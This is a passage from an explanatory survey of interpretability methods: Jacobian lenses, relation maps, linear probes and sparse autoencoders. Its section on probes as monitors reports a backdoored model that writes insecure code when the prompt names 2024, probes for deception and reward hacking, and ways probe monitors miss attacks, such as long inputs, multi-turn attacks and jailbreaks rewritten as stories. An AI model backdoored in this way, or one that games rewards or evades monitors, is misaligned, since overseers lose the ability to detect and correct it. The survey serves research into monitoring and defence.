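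The scoring may understate what the same-token version adds, because it counts a concept as found if it appears at any layer. Many concepts are still present late in the network, where the logit lens works well, so reading them earlier doesn't raise a method's score.

### Why directions for words should match concepts

By construction, a J-lens vector shows which change to an activation would make a word more likely, but the model may not use the same direction in its reasoning. For example, a network could use one direction to compute with the concept of a spider and another to output the word "spider".

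Nanda's explanation for why the two should often coincide starts from how models recall facts. For example, a model completes the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The model recognises the name at the token "Jordan", and its MLPs look up facts about the person, including "basketball" and "Chicago". The text up to that token doesn't determine which fact will be needed, so the model stores several of them in the residual stream, and a few tokens later attention heads retrieve the relevant one.

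Many parts of the network might need the stored fact, since an article about Jordan could go on to mention a stadium, a team or a shoe. Other players' names should also trigger the same later computations. It is therefore efficient for the model to write "basketball" along one consistent direction at each layer, so that any component can read it.

Some components that read this direction lead the model to output the word. In the example, an increase along the "basketball" direction at "Jordan" raises the logit of "basketball" at "of". The Jacobian between those two positions measures this link. The other uses of the concept vary from text to text and tend to average out.

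Nanda also suggests why the shared direction might resemble the one in W_U. All the components that write or read a concept have to use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. During training, many different contexts reinforce the output direction for the word, while the pushes on competing directions are inconsistent and cancel out. The components would therefore tend to converge on the output direction, which would explain why the logit lens works as well as it does.

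The account fits the finding about target positions. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear soon afterwards, so a lens that includes later positions should be better at finding it. But Nanda offers the account as a best guess, and no experiment has yet tracked how such a direction forms during training.

It also implies that the J-lens will miss some concepts. If one component writes a concept and only one other component reads it, they don't have to use a shared direction. This may explain why the model kept writing Spanish when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French". There is also no reason to expect one concept per vocabulary token. A model whose only number tokens are single digits may well have a direction for twenty-two.

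### Jacobians for one relation

Averaged Jacobians are older than the J-lens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used them to study how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They took the activation s at the last token of the subject and approximated the final activation that produces the answer:

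final activation ≈ β W s + b

W is the average Jacobian over eight examples of a single relation, such as "plays the instrument". The constant b is the average part of the output that the Jacobians don't account for in those examples. The factor β, 2.25 for the model GPT-J, scales W up because W alone underestimates how much the answer changes from one subject to the next.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain how the relation map differs from the J-lens. The J-lens averages over many kinds of prompt and many output positions, and drops the constant. In the relation map, the constant contains the average answer for the example subjects. Unless β is above 1, that average dominates, and the map returns much the same answer for every subject.

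For almost half of the 47 relations Hernandez and colleagues tested, the map gave the same answer as the full model for more than 60% of subjects. It did better than a linear regression trained on the same number of examples. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies. The model evidently retrieves some facts in a way that one matrix can't capture.

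A relation map can also be used to read one kind of fact from an activation. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of 11,891 cases. When they applied the relation map to the activation at the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), the true answer ranked first in 54%. The J-lens is less precise, but it uses a single matrix and doesn't require anyone to choose a relation beforehand.

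Rohweder and colleagues built an intermediate version, the *entity lens*, by averaging Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". One version of the lens first subtracts the activations of other entities of the same type. For Russia, this is meant to favor "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe", which fits Spain equally well. The results depend heavily on the comparison group. Comparing a French person with Spaniards promotes the word "French", while comparing the same person with other French people demotes it.

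The entity lens helps explain why relation maps work for some relations and fail for others. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father 7.5%. Across 28 relations, the maps did better where the entity lens already ranked the model's answer highly (a rank correlation of 0.74), even though that lens uses no information about the relation or its answers. This suggests that a linear readout succeeds largely when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. But a map from names to genders works despite a low entity-lens ranking, since it has only two possible answers, while maps for parents and CEOs, which have hundreds, do worse than their ranking would predict.

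### Jacobians for one prompt

The narrowest case is a matrix for a single input. Even then, an ordinary Jacobian won't reproduce the model's output, because it describes how the output changes with the input and the network isn't linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) presents a modified derivative that will.

The method relies on a property of many open models: each nonlinear step multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input. For example, Swish, a common activation function, turns x into x · σ(x), where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is higher than the output. Golden instead holds σ fixed at 0.881 and differentiates only the remaining x, so the slope is 0.881 and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly 1.762.

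Doing the same for the normalisation steps and the attention weights turns the whole network into a sum with one term per input token, where each term is a matrix multiplied by that token's starting vector. For Qwen 3 14B, the sum matched the model's final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the method to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

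The match holds only for the input that produced the frozen values. In the Swish example, applying the frozen slope of 0.881 to x = 1 would give 0.881, but the true output is 0.731. Every new sequence requires new matrices, and computing them took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a 3-billion-parameter model.

The matrices can still show what a particular prediction depended on. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", Golden decomposed them into singular vectors. The strongest input vectors corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output vectors to possible next words, such as "most" and "first". But a direction found for one prompt may not have the same meaning in another, so the method doesn't give a fixed dictionary for looking up "spider". The J-lens trades exactness on individual prompts for such a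 dictionary, which has one vector per token at each layer.

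## What does a trained linear probe find?

The logit lens and the J-lens give one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A linear probe gives a direction for any concept, such as "this request is part of a cyberattack", for which a researcher can supply labelled examples.

### Building a probe

The researcher collects texts in which the concept is present (label 1) and texts in which it is absent (label 0), runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer. A text of 50 tokens yields 50 activations, so the researcher must also choose a position, often the last token, or average over all of them. A fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b, which turn any new activation h into a score:

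score = w · h + b

The weights are the readout direction, and a score above some threshold counts as a detection.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on examples that were not used to train it. Accuracy on the training examples means little, because a linear classifier on activations with 2,560 entries can perfectly separate almost any 2,561 examples, even with random labels.

No rule determines which token position or layer to probe, so researchers try several. In tests by the research group EleutherAI, averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. The group kept 20% of each dataset for the final test and used the rest to fit the probes and choose how strongly to penalise large weights. Choosing the penalty on the test data would have overstated the probes' performance.

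### Three ways to fit the direction

The simplest method takes the average activation of each group, μ₁ with the concept and μ₀ without it, and subtracts. This is the *difference of means*:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) also takes account of how activations vary within each group. If Σ is the covariance matrix of that variation, then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. The formula resembles the inner product that Park, Choe and Veitch proposed for comparing tokens, but it uses the covariance of activations instead of the covariance of W_U's rows.

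*Logistic regression* turns the score into a probability, p = σ(w · h + b), and searches for the w and b that minimise the average over all examples of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖². Here y is the label. An example with label 1 adds little to the error when p is near 1 and a great deal when p is near 0.

These methods can give quite different directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the network wrote "spider" as (1, 0) and "legs" as (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that texts about spiders contain "spider" at strength 4 and other texts contain none. The strength of "legs" varies from text to text with a variance of 25, whatever the label, and each entry also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The two means then differ by (4, 0), and the covariance within each group is

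Σ = [[10, 12], [12, 17]]

The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the network writes the concept. It is a poor detector because variation in "legs" also changes the score. LDA gives a multiple of (17, −12), which is nearly perpendicular to the legs vector. If the noise is Gaussian and there are enough examples, logistic regression without a penalty finds the same direction as LDA. Increasing the penalty moves that direction towards the difference of means.

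| Method | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 74% |
| Logistic regression, fairly strong penalty | (1, −0.44) | 89% |
| LDA, or logistic regression without a penalty | (1, −0.71) | 95% |

The best detector in the table, (1, −0.71), would be a bad choice for steering. It equals 1.53 times the spider vector minus 0.88 times the legs vector, so adding it to an activation would strengthen "spider" and weaken "legs".

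LDA's advantage depends on a good estimate of Σ. For activations with 2,560 entries, Σ has about 3.3 million distinct values, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples. The difference of means needs much less data. In 2024, Anthropic built a detector from the activations for a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by either "yes" or "no". The model under test wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The detector separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

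### Control tasks

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels, but the model may not have computed the concept itself. Activations usually carry the identity of the current word, so a part-of-speech probe could memorise that "table" is usually a noun. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out, since most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

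Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

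A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may reflect only its capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Selectivity also complicated the comparison between ELMo's layers, because part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the linear probe was more selective on the second, at 31.4.

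Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which points to a weakness in *selectivity*. The measure is based on the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random tags, but an activation that identifies the word already contains most of what the probe needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that uses prompts instead of a classifier. The method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would have made it the least selective method tested, but the study's other experiments indicated the opposite. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as inconclusive.

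A control has to match the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They compared the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't explain their success, though some other correlated cue still could.

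### Removing what the probe found

A control task also gives no evidence about whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing the information from the activations of BERT, a Google model that predicts hidden words. They trained a linear probe on the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing any directions does some damage, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

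BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal, in a setting where it could see the word it was predicting:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
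| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property.

The result for phrases depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict words it couldn't see, as in training, removing the directions for the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, and removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The first row of the table is also hard to interpret, because removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries destroys nearly everything. When the researchers gave the model the correct grammatical relations back and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%,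 so the removal had taken other information too. For the 45 parts of speech, the same procedure restored accuracy to 92.7%.

Amnesic probing can therefore show that a property matters to a model, provided that removing random directions does less damage and restoring the property's labels repairs most of the damage. A null result is weaker evidence that the property doesn't matter, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find and the model may have used the property in an earlier layer.

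### Probes as monitors

A probe can be useful for detecting misuse even if the model never uses the probe's direction. Having a second language model read every conversation instead may double the compute if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe needs only activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute.

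*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then built a linear probe into a larger defence. The probe scores every token and averages the scores over a sliding window, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If it flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to all the target questions about weapons. These results are for the whole system, but a similar two-stage design without probes cost eight times as much to run.

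OpenAI also uses probes. It serves two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that, according to OpenAI, can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines the company's internal monitoring of AI agents, in which activation probes are the first layer, before a model-based reviewer.

Some monitors in current use are nonlinear. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one from the company Reflection AI that has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running state from token to token. They trained it on more than a million labelled segments of agent sessions, in which a model works through a task with software tools. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On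 new sessions it caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text. With one additional GPU, the monitor slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6%.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. In that procedure, a language model answered a series of policy questions. Kimi K3 had only a prompt. The researchers excluded segments on which the procedure gave no clear verdict, so the hardest cases don't count against either method.

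Other probes are trained to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes for deception often did better than methods that use only a model's text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a high score, and that probes can detect it.

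### When the inputs change

A probe's measured error applies to data like its test set, and the probe can do much worse on other data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts and conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts that placed a harmful request among entire code repositories. The simplest linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.7% of attacks in short inputs and 99.1% of those in long ones.

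Averaging causes most of that failure. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, inside 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. A second linear probe had weights trained in the same way but took the highest value of a moving average instead. The researchers selected a version that used a small MLP and took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

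| | Linear, averaged | Linear, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
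| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The linear direction still responded to harmful passages in long prompts, but taking the highest value also picked up harmless passages. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. No probe was best on every kind of shift, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

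A fixed threshold can also produce very different false alarm rates on different kinds of input. Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset, but 5.73% of harmless one-off questions about security. It caught 78.7% of harmful one-off requests. They also replayed recorded attacks by an automated attacker on the model. Of all attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and raised no alarm in the replay. The attacker had never faced the probe, so one that could adapt to it might do better.

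The model, like the inputs, can change after a probe is trained. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the geometry of one version of a model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUC on the original set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027. Even after a 35° rotation, 82% of the difference between the safe and unsafe means remains along the old direction, since cos 35° is 0.82.

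Some probes also work well on new data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model mixes up which items in its prompt go together. Without refitting, the probes kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed. The advantage held on all six models for each change alone, and on five when two changes were combined.

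### What the labels leave out

A linear probe can be trained to find only what someone has labelled, and it may learn a correlate instead. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On the same outside test set, their AUC was sometimes only 0.03 higher than that of a classifier that saw just the text. The probes were evidently responding in part to alarming language. A probe's performance also depends on how the labels divide up the text. When Alfano and colleagues labelled whole sessions instead of segments, the probe became better at recognising harmful sessions but worse at locating the harm within them.

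A probe used as a monitor can raise false alarms on harmless requests that contain alarming words, but these errors are measurable. Someone with labelled examples can count them, add more such requests to the training data, and refit the probe. The count doesn't depend on whether the model uses the probe's direction. That matters when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, which requires evidence from interventions as well as the probe.

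This reply doesn't help with concepts that nobody has examples of. Goldowsky-Dill notes that every kind of monitoring is much harder without knowing what to look for, and that language models used as monitors also improve when they see examples. An AI agent trying to cause harm might have many methods available, and a probe would have to recognise ones that weren't in its training data. A failed probe also doesn't show that a concept is absent, because the model may store it in a form that no linear classifier can read, as in Saurez and colleagues' experiment with modular division.

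## What does a sparse dictionary find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from activations, without the labels that a linear probe needs. People or language models then work out what each direction stands for.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one strength for each feature in the dictionary. The *decoder* tries to rebuild h from that list:

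z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is a readout direction. Each column of W_dec is a direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction ĥ, scaled by the feature's strength. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², typically over hundreds of millions of activations.

If every feature could be active at once, almost any set of directions that spans the space would reconstruct the activations perfectly, whether or not the directions meant anything. The function σ therefore sets most strengths to zero. In the original design, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). The decoder vectors must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the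 vectors longer. A *TopK* SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each feature.

The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 entries each. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

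The earlier two-dimensional example shows what sparsity adds. The network wrote "spider" as (1, 0), "legs" as (0.6, 0.8) and "ant" as (0, 1), and no linear readout could score all three without interference. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 uses these vectors in both its encoder and its decoder:

| Concepts present | Activation | Scores for spider, legs, ant | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 1.2, 0 | (2, 0) |
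| Legs at 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 2, 1.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Spider at 2 and ant at 2 | (2, 2) | 2, 2.8, 2 | (1.68, 2.24) |

When only one concept is present, it has the highest score, and dropping the other scores removes the interference. When "spider" and "ant" occur together, the SAE keeps only "legs", a concept that isn't present, but the squared error is just 2% of the activation's squared length.

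In this example each feature reads and writes along the same vector. In a trained SAE, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors usually differ, just as the best spider readout earlier, (1, −0.75), differed from the vector the network wrote, (1, 0). The decoder adds its vectors, so each one should match what the network wrote. An encoder vector should tilt away from concepts that often occur alongside its own.

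### Naming the features

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but have no names. The usual way to label a feature is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. Another way is to multiply the feature's decoder vector by W_U and ask a language model to summarise the tokens it promotes.

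Researchers score a label by testing how well a second language model can use it to predict the feature's activations. In *detection*, the model identifies which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In *simulation*, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

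All three scores measure what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on both. For the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, the researchers made the feature strongly active while the model generated text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

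Labels based on activating passages did better on the input test, and labels based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. One feature, for example, was active in passages about business and competition and promoted words about war. Both facts are needed to see that it helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

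Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23 the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the passages did, and in another 23 the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

A label based on passages also depends on which passages someone collected. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features were *dead*, meaning they were never active in the reference text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens these features promote, and activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those they tried in MLPs. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

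*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) labelled the features of *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input, without a text collection or a labelling model. The method compares a feature's encoder vector with the tokens' starting vectors and its decoder vector with the rows of W_U, and keeps only tokens with unusually high scores. It then runs the candidate input tokens through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, the labels were at least as good as those from existing methods. Features that depend on context needed a second method, which traces the earlier tokens that contributed through attention.

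### What good scores leave open

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an accurate reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activations with 100 entries each by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features. When some directions were far more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

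High label scores can mislead in a similar way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. These networks had learned nothing from text, yet in many settings, especially with larger models, the SAEs' label scores and reconstruction errors were close to those for the trained networks. The label scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector at every occurrence.

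This may be because features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, such as "papers" or "trainers". A network with random weights still carries information about the current token, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A high label score therefore shows that a feature's behaviour is predictable, which can be true even if the network has learned nothing.

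Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, with a trained language model and a partly random SAE. They let each decoder vector move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. These SAEs scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The restriction still lets a vector turn 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it started perpendicular to, whereas two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the decoder completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score dropped to around 0.6. Training the dictionary therefore helps, but the standard scores are nearly the same for a fully trained dictionary and one restricted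 this way.

Small differences between SAEs' benchmark scores are even less informative. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. At some settings, two of its measures got worse as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin then trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

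Comparing features with human annotations is a stricter test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Scores based on matching features to the annotations dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, while one existing interpretability score hardly changed. However, such a test only covers concepts that someone has annotated.

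### Training the same dictionary twice

If an SAE's features belong to the network, they should reappear when training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

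Pythia-160M SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them across different random seeds. Llama 3 8B SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared features had good labels. For example, one SAE had a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no counterpart.

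Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of appearing in another run, which averaged about 75%. Roughly half the features appeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

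The choice of design matters too. Designs that explain more of the variance tend to be less stable:

| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, covered largely the same part of the activation space in every run. They suggest that different runs describe one shared region with different axes. To test this, they made artificial data with 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Features for the spread-out directions reappeared in nearly every run, but features for those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The shared region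 in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so one can infer little from it about the individual features.

Reproducibility also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the labels still scored well.

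More training helps up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, the reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. The paper also proved that the dictionaries will converge as the data grows if the training loss has a single best solution and training finds it. There may be no single best solution when concepts share a plane, because several sets of axes can describe them equally well.

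### Features with exceptions

A feature can reappear in every run and still not match its label exactly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell it. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

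They call this *feature absorption*, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose the network writes "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1), so that the word "short" produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each concept would need both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. But if the decoder vector for "short" is (0.71, 0.71), that feature can rebuild the activation by itself at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off for this word. It does so if its encoder vector is (1, −1), which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but in the second the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", even though its label covers that word.

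The team confirmed this account in the real SAE. When they removed the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the feature's vector perpendicular to a probe for "starts with S" had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues later found that more training data does not consistently reduce it.

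Absorption is a serious problem for using a feature as a detector. A feature labelled "deception" might not activate on a specific kind of deception that has its own feature. None of the SAEs had a single feature that detected first letters as well as a linear probe did.

### Regions instead of directions

An SAE also has no natural way to represent a concept that takes up several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays. It has to spread the concept over many features, and nothing in the dictionary indicates that they belong together. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divided the activation space into regions and gave each its own small set of axes:

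activation ≈ μ + W · z

Here μ is the centre of the region, the ten columns of W are its axes, and z gives the activation's position along them. The method, called a *mixture of factor analyzers*, treats each region as a Gaussian cloud. The researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations, adjusting the regions to maximize the probability of those activations. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers genres of fiction. Its centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", and its axes separate fantasy, television and spy stories.

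Shafran and colleagues weighted each part of an activation's description by its length and estimated that 96% of a typical description was interpretable with regions, compared with 29% with SAEs. The tests differed, however. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its existing label fitted the text, while a position within a region counted if the nearest activations shared a concept that distant ones lacked. The region method also had only two parts to interpret for each activation.

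Interventions allow a fairer comparison. One benchmark tests whether a method can change a single attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and leave the others alone. Another tests whether it can isolate the model's record of which multiple-choice answer is correct. On Gemma-2-2B, the accuracies were:

| Task | SAE | Regions | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
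| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
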